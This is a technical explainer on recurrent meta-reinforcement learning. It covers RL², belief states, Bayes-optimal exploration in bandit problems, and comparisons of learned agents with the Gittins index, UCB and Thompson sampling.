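# Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning: learning algorithms that run in an agent's hidden state

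## Training one recurrent agent on many tasks

Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning is a method for training a neural network so that it can keep learning new tasks after training ends. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning trains the agent on many related tasks instead of one, and gives it a network with a memory that the network updates as the agent acts. After enough training, the network will improve at a new task while performing it, even with its weights frozen.

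In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to play slot machines with two arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network isn't told either one. It gets 100 pulls on each machine. After training the network on 20,000 machines, the experimenters set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. On a new machine, the network samples both arms and settles on the better one. Random play would win 50 of the 100 pulls on average, and a player who knew the better arm from the start would win about 67. The network's weights stay fixed during these pulls, and only the activity it passes to itself from one pull to the next changes. If the experimenter wipes that activity, the network has to start over.

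### Tasks, policies and regret

The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps after which a run stops. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return over one run.

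Often the agent does not see the full state, only an observation that depends on it. The task is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and a good policy has to use the history of observations, because the latest one may not be enough to choose an action. An unfamiliar task is also partially observable, even for an agent that can see exactly where it is. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the true state as the ordinary state plus the identity of the task, which is hidden from the agent.

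A bandit, like the slot machine above, is an MDP with a single state. There is nowhere to go, so the whole difficulty lies in dividing a limited number of pulls between exploring (finding out what the arms pay) and exploiting (pulling the one that looks best). Experimenters usually score play by its regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm throughout:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

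where $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payout of the arm pulled at time $t$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best arm. If the arms pay with probability 0.8 and 0.3, every pull of the worse one adds 0.5 to the regret, whether or not that particular pull happened to pay.

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next: $h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input and $\theta$ are the weights. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit), add learned gates that control what enters the memory and what stays there, which makes it easier to retain information over many steps.

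### The procedure

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its most common name. The square refers to using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one. Training starts from a task distribution, meaning a set of tasks with a probability for each. The distribution doesn't have to be written as a formula, because training only needs samples from it. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in what earns reward or in how actions change the state.

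For each task drawn, the agent plays a fixed number of episodes, each a run from a starting state to termination. At every step, the network receives the current state or observation, its own last action, the reward that action brought, and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. It updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples one. When an episode ends, the environment goes back to a starting state, but the network keeps its hidden state, which resets only when a new task begins. After a batch of tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights.

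```
initialise weights θ
repeat:
    for each task in the batch:
        draw a task M from the task distribution
        h ← initial hidden state              (once per task)
        a, r, d ← placeholder values
        for episode = 1 to H:
            s ← a starting state of M
            until the episode ends:
                h ← f_θ(h, s, a, r, d)        (inner learning)
                a ← sample from π_θ(· | h)
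                s, r, d ← response of M to a
    update θ to raise the return over whole tasks   (outer learning)
```

Testing runs the same program without the last line.

The two founding papers use the same two words in opposite ways. Duan and colleagues call the whole stretch spent on one task a "trial", made up of "episodes", while Wang and colleagues call it an "episode", made up of "trials". Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a further term, "meta-episode". Beck and colleagues offer "lifetime" as a synonym for the whole stretch, and this term is hard to misread. From here on, a *lifetime* is all the time an agent spends on one task without a reset of its hidden state, and an *episode* is one run from start to termination within it. A lifetime may hold one episode or many.

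In those terms, the weights should maximise the expected return of a lifetime, averaged over the task distribution $p(M)$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid M, \theta)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{HT-1} \gamma^t r_t \right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of episodes in a lifetime, $T$ is the number of steps in each episode, and $\tau$ is the full record of what happened. The sum continues across episode boundaries. Without discounting, maximising this quantity is the same as minimising regret, because regret is the best available return minus the agent's return, and the best available return on a given task does not depend on the agent.

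Researchers call the slow change of the weights the outer loop and the adaptation within a lifetime the inner loop. The outer loop uses ordinary training methods, and the choice of algorithm is fairly open. Duan and colleagues trained a GRU with trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM with advantage actor-critic, in which the network also predicts its future return and training strengthens the actions that turn out better than predicted. Their bandit network had only 48 LSTM units. For the 100-pull bandit, they unrolled the network over all 100 steps when computing the weight update, so an error in a late choice could correct how the network had stored the result of an early pull. The outer loop thus shapes the memory by favoring contents that lead to more reward later, without anyone specifying what the hidden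 state should hold.

### Why each part is there

A network without recurrence chooses each action from the current input alone, so it cannot keep a record of which slot machine arm has paid. That record is the only information it could use to choose between arms over a lifetime of 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues cite a maze experiment by Mirowski and colleagues in which the goal was in a new place each lifetime. An agent with stacked LSTMs needed about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a feedforward network did not get any faster. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of recurrence, because the feedforward network saw only the current image and lacked the reward and action inputs.

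The training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, but the network itself receives the reward only if it is supplied as an input. Once the weights are frozen, that input is the only way the reward can affect the agent's behavior. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and left everything else unchanged, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks, including the easiest, where one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network also needs its last action as an input, because the program samples the action from the network's output probabilities, outside the network. Without that input, the hidden state would hold a reward but no reliable record of which action earned it. The termination flag marks a jump back to the start as a reset, so that the network can distinguish it from a consequence of its last action.

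Exploration is worth learning because the objective sums reward over the lifetime. Another of Wang and colleagues' bandits shows the size of the effect. It has eleven arms and a lifetime of five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which arm gives 5. A pull of the eleventh arm yields only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random guess among the other ten. But over five pulls, using the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times yields 20.55 on average, while guessing until the good arm turns up and then staying with it yields 11. Outer learning on the five-pull return found the first strategy. An objective that covered only one pull at a time would not have favored it.

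The same logic applies between episodes. Duan and colleagues put an agent in a random maze for two episodes with the target in the same place, so that a thorough search in the first episode helps the agent in the second. An agent trained on the return of a single episode would have no incentive to remember where the target was after reaching it. RL² counts the reward from every step, but some researchers exclude rewards from the first few episodes, which Beck and colleagues describe as a free exploration period. This encourages riskier exploration.

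Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in all their experiments, so a reward 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its full value in training, and one 500 steps later counts for less than 1%. Some of their bandit tasks last 500 pulls, and they score the agent on total reward without discounting. The training objective therefore gives early exploration less weight than the evaluation does.

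The last requirement is that the tasks vary. If every training machine had the better arm on the left, outer learning could store "pull left" in the weights, and the agent would not need its hidden state to choose an arm. Working out the task from experience increases reward only when different tasks call for different behaviour and the observation does not reveal which task it is. In that case, the agent must act on a running estimate of which task it faces, ideally a full probability distribution over tasks (a belief state).

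The choice of tasks also determines what the network learns to assume. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on machines where the two winning probabilities always add up to 1, so a bad result on one arm is evidence that the other is good. Those networks learned to use this link, but on machines without it they did worse than networks trained on unrelated arms. In general, a network that has learned the regularities of its training tasks can learn very fast on new tasks that share them, but it isn't guaranteed to do well on other tasks.

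### Learning in weights and learning in activations

The network therefore learns in two different ways. Outer learning changes the weights permanently, by a rule that humans designed. It needs enormous amounts of experience; the bandit network at the start of this section trained on two million pulls. Inner learning changes the hidden state at every step, needs perhaps a few dozen pulls, and is lost at the next reset. No human designed its rule, which is whatever computation the trained weights carry out on the hidden state. Wang and colleagues stress that this rule need not resemble the algorithm that trained the weights, and that it can have its own effective learning rate and way of exploring.

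With its weights frozen, a recurrent agent is one fixed policy that takes the whole history as input. As Beck and colleagues note, its inner learning algorithm and its policy merge into this single policy. A sceptic could object that the network is therefore not learning at all, but the same description fits any learning algorithm. A program that estimates the payout of each arm and pulls the one with the highest estimate is also a fixed rule from histories to actions, and its code does not change as its estimates do. "Learning algorithm" and "policy for a partially observable problem" are two descriptions of the same object. Whether the first description helps explain how the network works inside is an empirical question, and observing behaviour alone may not be enough to answer it.

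The main alternative is gradient-based meta-learning. Its best-known example, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), trains starting weights so that one or a few ordinary gradient steps on data from a new task produce a good policy. MAML therefore still adapts by changing its weights with a hand-designed rule after whole episodes, while a recurrent agent adapts by changing its activations with a learned rule after every time step.

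### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network could learn how to learn long predates deep reinforcement learning. In 1993, Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a recurrent network that receives its own errors through input units and uses output units to read and change any of its own weights, including those that control the changes. He presented it as a thought experiment for supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answers, and ran no experiments.

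Meta-learning from reward followed soon after. Wang and colleagues credit the term "meta-RL" to *Simple principles of metalearning* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1996). The next year, *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, by the same three researchers, presented a method that looks quite unlike RL². The agent had a single life with no resets and treated changes to its own policy as actions it could take. From time to time, the algorithm checked whether reward had come in faster since each surviving change than before it, and undid the changes that failed.

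The recurrent method descends directly from work on networks that learn with fixed weights, which Cotter and Conwell began in 1990. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) turned this work into a training method. They noted that any recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very bad one, and that gradient descent on the weights can improve it. In one experiment, the network had to learn Boolean functions of two inputs, of which there are sixteen. The function changed without warning every 256 steps, and at each step the network also received the correct answer for the previous step. Of the designs they tried, only the LSTM fully succeeded. With its weights fixed, it learned a new Boolean function in about ten steps, and a larger version learned quadratic functions in about 35.

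The Boolean learner's memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions. A second network, trained on a family of functions with three continuous parameters, kept three continuous values in memory. In both cases, the memory held the right number and type of values to record which task the network was facing, though neither network was explicitly trained to do this.

RL² makes one change to this setup, giving the network its last action and the resulting reward instead of the last correct answer. This makes the problem much harder. The network receives the correct answer whatever it does, but a reward gives information only about the action taken, so the network must also learn which actions to try in order to gain information. Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, developed this approach independently and published it in November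 2016. Duan's group mostly used tasks with little structure, such as random MDPs, and asked whether a learned algorithm could match the textbook ones. Wang's group preferred tasks with hidden regularities that a general-purpose algorithm would miss.

Hoppmann and Scholz still treat RL² as the reference method for agents that adapt through memory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses it as the baseline, with 256 recurrent units, and *METTA* (2026) keeps the same four inputs but replaces the recurrent core with a newer kind of memory. Opinions differ on whether recurrence is still the norm. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) calls a recurrent policy the default choice, while according to *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) the field has lately turned more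 often to transformers, which read the stored sequence of past steps directly instead of summarising it in a hidden state.

### Three hand-designed algorithms for comparison

Bandit problems make a good test because decades of research have produced strong algorithms to compare against. Three of these algorithms come up often.

UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payout so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, UCB1, the score of arm $i$ at time $t$ is

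$$\hat\mu_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{T_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payout observed so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm and $c$ is a constant to tune. With $c = 1$ and 54 pulls behind it, an arm pulled 4 times gets a bonus of about 1.4 and an arm pulled 50 times one of about 0.4, so neglected arms keep getting another chance.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout, draws one random value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with about the probability that the arm is the best.

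The Gittins index assigns each arm a number that accounts for both its expected payout and the value of learning more about it. Roughly, it is the guaranteed payment per pull that would leave a player indifferent between taking the payment and playing the arm, with the freedom to stop at any time. Always pulling the arm with the highest index maximizes expected return over the task distribution when pulls go on forever and later rewards count for less. The guarantee that Duan and colleagues cite covers only this case, although Wang and colleagues describe the index as optimal for a fixed number of pulls as well. With 10 or 100 pulls, the index is a very strong baseline, but a network can beat it without contradicting any theorem. The index is also hard to compute exactly, so experimenters use approximations.

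In their comparison, Duan and colleagues gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution of payout probabilities as a starting point. The recurrent network was not given this distribution and had to learn what it needed from the machines it trained on.

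## Why the best possible memory tracks a belief about the task

Outer learning does not specify what the hidden state will hold. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by describing the best possible agent and working out what it would have to remember. The description comes from research on partially observable problems, which long predates recurrent meta-reinforcement learning.

### The task as a hidden variable

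Because the agent cannot see which task it faces, Beck and colleagues treat a whole lifetime as a single run of one large POMDP. Its state is the pair $(M, s_t)$, where $M$ is the task and $s_t$ the ordinary state. The reward function is part of what the agent doesn't know, so the observations must include the reward, unlike in most POMDPs.

As in any POMDP, the best policy depends on the history $\tau_t$, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to time $t$. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) calls the history plus the starting probabilities the complete information state. This state is always enough to choose the best action, because it contains all the information the agent has, but it grows at every step.

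A summary can replace the history if it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it meets two conditions. The agent must be able to update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. The summary must also give the same probabilities as the full history for both the current hidden state and the next observation.

The standard choice is the belief state, $b_t(M) = P(M \mid \tau_t)$, which assigns each task its probability given the history. Before the first step it equals the task distribution $p(M)$. After that, Bayes' rule updates it:

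$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{b_t(M)\; P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, M)}{\sum_{M'} b_t(M')\; P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, M')}$$

Each task's probability goes up or down according to how well the task predicted what just happened. For example, suppose a slot machine has one arm that pays with probability 0.8 and one that pays with probability 0.3, and either may be on the left. The belief that the better arm is on the left starts at 0.5. If the left arm pays, the belief rises to 0.73, and a second payment from that arm raises it to 0.88. If the left arm then fails to pay on the third pull, the belief falls to 0.67.

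The agent's action probabilities do not appear in the formula. The agent chose the left arm without access to $M$, so the choice itself is no evidence about which arm is good. Ortega, Wang and colleagues make this explicit in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) by treating past actions as interventions and only the responses to them as data.

Hauskrecht notes that a belief about the current state is not sufficient when actions or observations are delayed.

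### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

An agent's best action depends on its history only through the ordinary state and the belief. So adding the belief to the state makes the problem Markov again. Researchers call the pair $(s, b)$ a hyperstate. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the idea to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. The formulation now in use, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, comes from Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002).

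In this process, every probability is an average over the tasks that are still possible:

$$P(s', r \mid s, b, a) = \sum_M b(M)\, P_M(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The belief then moves by Bayes' rule, so the action and its outcome fully determine the next belief $b'$. With $n$ steps left and no discounting, the highest expected return from hyperstate $(s,b)$ satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

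$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} P(s', r \mid s, b, a)\,\big[\, r + V_{n-1}(s', b')\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the discounted version for problems in which the agent knows the reward function. In an ordinary MDP, an action is good if it brings reward or leads to a good state. Here it can also be good because of the belief it leads to. Exploration therefore needs no separate bonus, because $V_{n-1}(s', b')$ already includes its value.

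Here $n$ is the number of steps left in the lifetime, which may include several more episodes. For this reason, *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) uses separate symbols for the lifetime and episode horizons.

The policy that always takes the maximising action is the Bayes-optimal policy. Beck and colleagues point out that RL² trains on the same objective that this policy maximises. If we could solve the Bellman equation directly, we wouldn't need to train a network, but for most problems we can't. Even Duff and Barto's smallest example, with two states and two actions, has a hyperstate consisting of the current state plus eight numbers, two for each unknown transition probability. The number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the horizon.

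### A problem with two pulls

Bandits are simpler because they have only one ordinary state, so the belief is the entire hyperstate. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $x$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Two pulls remain.

If the agent has not tried the unknown arm by the last pull, that arm's expected payout is 0.5, so the known arm is better. With two pulls left, the unknown arm is the better choice. If the agent pulls the known arm first, it learns nothing, so it should pull the known arm again, for an expected total of 1.10.

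The unknown arm pays only 0.5 on average at the first pull, but the result changes the belief. After a success, Bayes' rule multiplies the flat density over $x$ by $x$. Rescaled, that gives the density $2x$, whose mean is 2/3. After a failure the density is $2(1-x)$, with a mean of 1/3. The agent should therefore stay with the unknown arm after a success and switch to the known one after a failure:

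$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

So exploring pays, though barely. It costs 0.05 on the first pull and raises the expected value of the second from 0.55 to 0.608.

The break-even point comes from replacing 0.55 with a general probability $p$ between 1/2 and 2/3 and setting the two totals equal:

$$2p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac{p}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.556$$

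With one pull left, the break-even point is 1/2, and with three pulls left, the same reasoning gives 13/22, or about 0.591. The longer the remaining lifetime, the better a known arm has to be to justify ignoring an unknown one. These break-even values are finite-lifetime versions of the Gittins index.

Information has value here only because it can change the next action. If the known arm gave a reward of 0.7, the agent would go back to it even after a success on the unknown arm, since 2/3 is less than 0.7. Trying the unknown arm would then only lower the expected total reward, so the optimal agent would not try it and would learn nothing about it. More generally, with finitely many steps left, the optimal value is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of the belief, a result Hauskrecht credits to Sondik. Such a maximum is convex, so an observation that could move the belief in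 either direction can raise the average value but never lower it.

A shortcut called certainty equivalence is to plan as if the current averages were the true payouts. Here that means comparing 0.55 with 0.5 and pulling the known arm twice. Duff and Barto discuss this rule and its main defect, which is that an option that looks bad at the start may be excellent, and the agent may never find out.

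### How little the agent has to remember

After $k$ successes and $f$ failures on the unknown arm, the density over $x$ is proportional to $x^k(1-x)^f$ and its mean is $(k+1)/(k+f+2)$. Neither depends on the order of the results, so the two counts contain all the information the history provides about the arm. For a machine with two unknown, independent arms, the agent needs four counts. After 20 pulls of such a machine, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

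The agent must also know how many pulls remain, because the best action can change at the last pull. Four counts are enough for this too, since they add up to the number of pulls made. With one known arm, the agent must also count its pulls on that arm, although they give no information about $x$.

The best summary depends on the task distribution. When the payout probabilities of Wang and colleagues' two machines sum to 1, a success on the left is the same evidence as a failure on the right, so the agent can keep two totals instead of four counts. In their eleven-arm bandit, all the agent needs to know about the task is which of ten arms is the good one.

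### Why training on return aims at the Bayes-optimal policy

Ortega and colleagues argue that training pushes an RL² network towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, even though the network is never given a belief, a prior or Bayes' rule. Their argument is easiest to see for prediction. Suppose a network is trained to give the probability of heads on each toss of a coin, whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 for each sequence of tosses. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. In two thirds of the sequences that open with heads, the second toss is also heads, because coins biased towards heads are more likely to land heads first. A network that minimises average loss will therefore output 2/3 after an opening head. This is the Bayesian prediction, but the network only had to fit a frequency in its training data to reach it.

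Ortega and colleagues describe the data as already filtered by Bayes' rule. Among all training sequences that begin the same way, the hidden tasks occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The network does the inference during training and stores the result in its weights.

For an agent that acts, the argument begins with the return that outer learning raises. Averaged over many lifetimes, it is a sample estimate of the objective $J(\theta)$. The agent doesn't see $M$ and starts every lifetime from the same hidden state, so its actions can depend on the task only through the history. For any policy $\pi$ of this kind, the expected return can be written in two ways:

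$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid M, \pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid \pi}\Big[\sum_t \sum_M b_t(M)\, R_M(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The left side, which is sampled during training, contains no beliefs. The right side is the objective of the Bayes-adaptive process, in which every reward is an average under the current belief. The two sides are equal, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other, and a fully optimised agent is therefore Bayes-optimal.

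In the two-pull problem, if the agent tries the unknown arm first in 900 training lifetimes, about 450 of those pulls succeed. In these 450 lifetimes, a second pull would succeed about 300 times on the unknown arm and about 248 times on the known arm. In the other 450, where the first pull failed, the figures are about 150 and 248. An algorithm that reinforces whichever choice earned more reward will therefore learn to stay after a success and switch after a failure, which is the same rule that follows from comparing posterior means.

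### What the argument assumes

Stated this way, the conclusion is almost true by definition, because a Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises $J$. The substantive assumptions are in the conditions, and each of them can fail.

The network needs enough memory to distinguish all the histories that call for different behaviour. Ortega and colleagues note that when no two histories are interchangeable, the number of cases the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the lifetime. Bandits are an easy case because the order of results doesn't matter.

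The result also requires outer learning to reach the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". It is stronger for agents than for predictors, because an agent's training data depend on its current policy, while a predictor's data are the same whatever it predicts. An agent that stops exploring early will not generate the lifetimes in which exploration would have increased reward. The training scheme Ortega and colleagues outline therefore starts with random actions and gradually commits to those that look best, so that the network has time to sample the alternatives.

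Even with good coverage, the signal can be weak. In the two-pull problem, exploring adds an average of 0.008 to the return per lifetime, while a single lifetime returns 0, 1 or 2. Someone comparing only average returns would need about 15,000 lifetimes of each policy before the difference was as large as its standard error.

The test tasks must come from the training distribution, since that distribution is the prior. Suppose an agent has learned the two-pull problem with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, and then meets machines whose unknown arm pays with probability at most 0.5. It will still try the unknown arm first, because that is optimal under the training distribution, and will earn about 0.75 per lifetime instead of 1.10.

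Finally, the horizon and the discount factor must match. An agent that trained for two pulls and gets only one will pull the unknown arm. If the training objective discounts the second pull by a factor below 6/7, exploring lowers the expected return, so the optimal agent picks the known arm twice. In a lifetime longer than those in training, the network reaches hidden states it has never visited, and the argument doesn't establish how it will behave there.

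In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) likewise conclude that the meta-trained agent is Bayes-optimal if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They add that one or both conditions may fail in more complex problems.

The argument does not require anyone to set up separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor with finitely many memory states that learns from one endless sequence, produced by a source that also has finitely many states. At least one memory state must recur infinitely often. The stretches between its recurrences can serve as lifetimes, with the source's state at the start of each stretch as the hidden task. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and count it among the open problems of AI safety, because designers cannot easily control what such a system learns.

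### A Thompson sampler is not Bayes-optimal

Thompson sampling also maintains a posterior belief, but *Knowledge is reward* (2021) presents it as an approximation to the optimal policy. The agent draws one possible task from its belief and acts as if that task were the true one.

In the two-pull problem, a Thompson sampler draws a value for $x$ and pulls the unknown arm if the value is above 0.55. This happens on 45% of first pulls, however many pulls remain, because the rule ignores the time left. Its expected total over two pulls is about 1.074, compared with 1.108 for the optimal policy and 1.10 even for an agent that never pulls the unknown arm.

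The gap is much larger in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit. The eleventh arm is informative, but it is not the best arm to pull in any possible task. A Thompson sampler always acts as if it knew the task, so it never pulls that arm. It has to guess among the other ten, which earns little more than half as much as pulling the informative arm first.

The two kinds of agent are also trained differently. Ortega and colleagues train a Thompson sampler by having the network predict the actions of an expert that knows the task, which requires an expert policy for every training task. Training on return requires no experts, and its target is the Bayes-optimal policy. Both agents can hold exactly the same belief in memory, so finding a correct belief inside a network would not show that the network makes the best use of it.

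### From optimal behaviour to the contents of memory

The argument so far concerns behaviour, but Ortega and colleagues also claim that the hidden state moves like a machine that tracks sufficient statistics. For the coin, theory predicts a grid of states, one for each pair of heads and tails counts, with each toss moving the machine one step along the grid. They trained a predictor with 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden states in two dimensions. The plot looks very similar to the predicted grid, but the comparison is by eye and covers only one small network on one simple task.

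An agent can behave optimally without having the most economical memory. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so an ideal Bayesian predictor would be in the same state after both. A network could store them as two different states and make the same prediction from each, without losing reward. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not enforce a minimal set of states, and that training runs from different random starting weights can produce different machines. Mikulik and colleagues likewise see no explicit incentive in training to use fewer states.

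At the extreme, a network could keep a verbatim record of everything that has happened and work out the best action from it at each step. It may even start out with such a record, since Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights already sends almost every history to its own state. If so, the information needed to compute the belief is present before training begins, and training still has to produce a way of using it. Experiments on the hidden state are needed to tell whether training also compresses the record into something like a belief.

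*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* describes the belief state as the minimal sufficient statistic, but acting optimally in a particular problem may require much less. In the two-pull problem, the optimal agent only has to remember whether its first pull gave a reward, which is one bit. An agent with no memory, which always pulls the known arm, gets 99% of the optimal return. A score close to the optimum is therefore weak evidence about what an agent remembers, unless forgetting would lower the score substantially.

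Recent theoretical work examines when good performance requires an agent to keep something like a belief. If two histories require different actions and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them, the agent will act wrongly after at least one of them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that the classical theorems show only that an agent can act optimally using a belief, and it proves a partial converse. If an agent has low average regret across many tasks of predicting what will follow from given actions, its memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different outcomes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that succeed across a family of tasks without being told which one they face. Earlier theorems of this type assumed that the agent received the task as an input. Without that input, whatever the agent knows about the task must be in its memory.

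These results depend on what the agent has to do. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), an agent whose goals refer to the real states of the world may need to know transition probabilities even when it cannot observe those states, while in other settings it can be optimal without that knowledge. A bandit network's only goal is to collect reward, so training selects only for the distinctions that affect its next pulls. Its return is the same whether or not the hidden state contains the rest of the belief.

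## Reward earned, compared with hand-designed algorithms

If outer learning fully succeeds, the agent earns as much reward on average as any agent could. Reward is easy to measure, so it was the first evidence researchers collected. Duan's group and Wang's group both froze their trained networks, tested them on new tasks, and compared their reward with that of hand-designed algorithms for the same problems.

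### Bandits with 5, 10 and 50 arms

Duan and colleagues used bandits whose arms pay 1 or 0, with each payout probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They varied the number of arms and the number of pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 new bandits for each combination. They gave the hand-designed algorithms some help by tuning every adjustable constant separately for each combination. They could only approximate the Gittins index, so they tried several approximations and kept the one that scored best.

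In the table, "greedy" means pulling the arm with the highest average reward so far. The third column gives the expected reward of a player who knew the best arm from the start. With $k$ arms, this is $k/(k+1)$ per pull, the expected value of the largest of $k$ uniform draws.

| Arms | Pulls | Best arm known | Gittins | UCB1 | Thompson | Greedy | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
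| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 90.9 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 98.0 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 416.7 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 454.5 | 437.8 | 437.1 | 429.5 | 395.0 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 490.2 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

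With 5 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned 78.7 and the Gittins index earned 78.3, which is best treated as a tie. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with a different kind of network and reported a 95% confidence interval of ±1.0 for the same number of arms and pulls.

In the ten-pull rows, the greedy rule, UCB1, the Gittins index and RL² all earn 6.6 or 6.7 with five arms, although the three hand-designed rules choose arms in different ways. A network's score of 6.7 is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm it has learned, which could be close to any of these three rules or different from all of them.

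Thompson sampling is a weak baseline when there are many arms and few pulls. Suppose there are 50 arms and the first one pulled gives a reward. Thompson sampling pulls it again only if its random draw for that arm is higher than the draws for all 49 untried arms, which happens with probability 2/51, or about 4%. It therefore keeps trying new arms and, over ten pulls, earns barely more than random play.

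At 500 pulls, RL² earns less than the Gittins index for every number of arms. The gap is largest with 50 arms, where RL² earns 438.9 and the index earns 463.7. That is only 5% less reward, but RL²'s regret, its shortfall from a player who knows the best arm, is about 51, compared with about 27 for the index. Most of the reward in a long bandit is easy to get, so algorithms look more similar in total reward than in regret.

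### The Gittins index as a yardstick

The Gittins index is guaranteed to be optimal only for endless play with discounted rewards, so a network can beat it over a fixed lifetime. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) corrects a 2012 paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, which had claimed without proof that the index was also optimal for fixed lifetimes. Wang and colleagues used the software from the 2012 paper and repeated its error.

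According to Mishra and colleagues, a network can earn more reward than the index over short lifetimes by starting to exploit sooner. That may be right, but Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, notes that an index computed with a discount factor tends to explore less than the optimal policy for a fixed lifetime. So where the network has an advantage, it could come from exploring less or from exploring more, depending on which approximation the network was compared with, and the reward totals do not show which.

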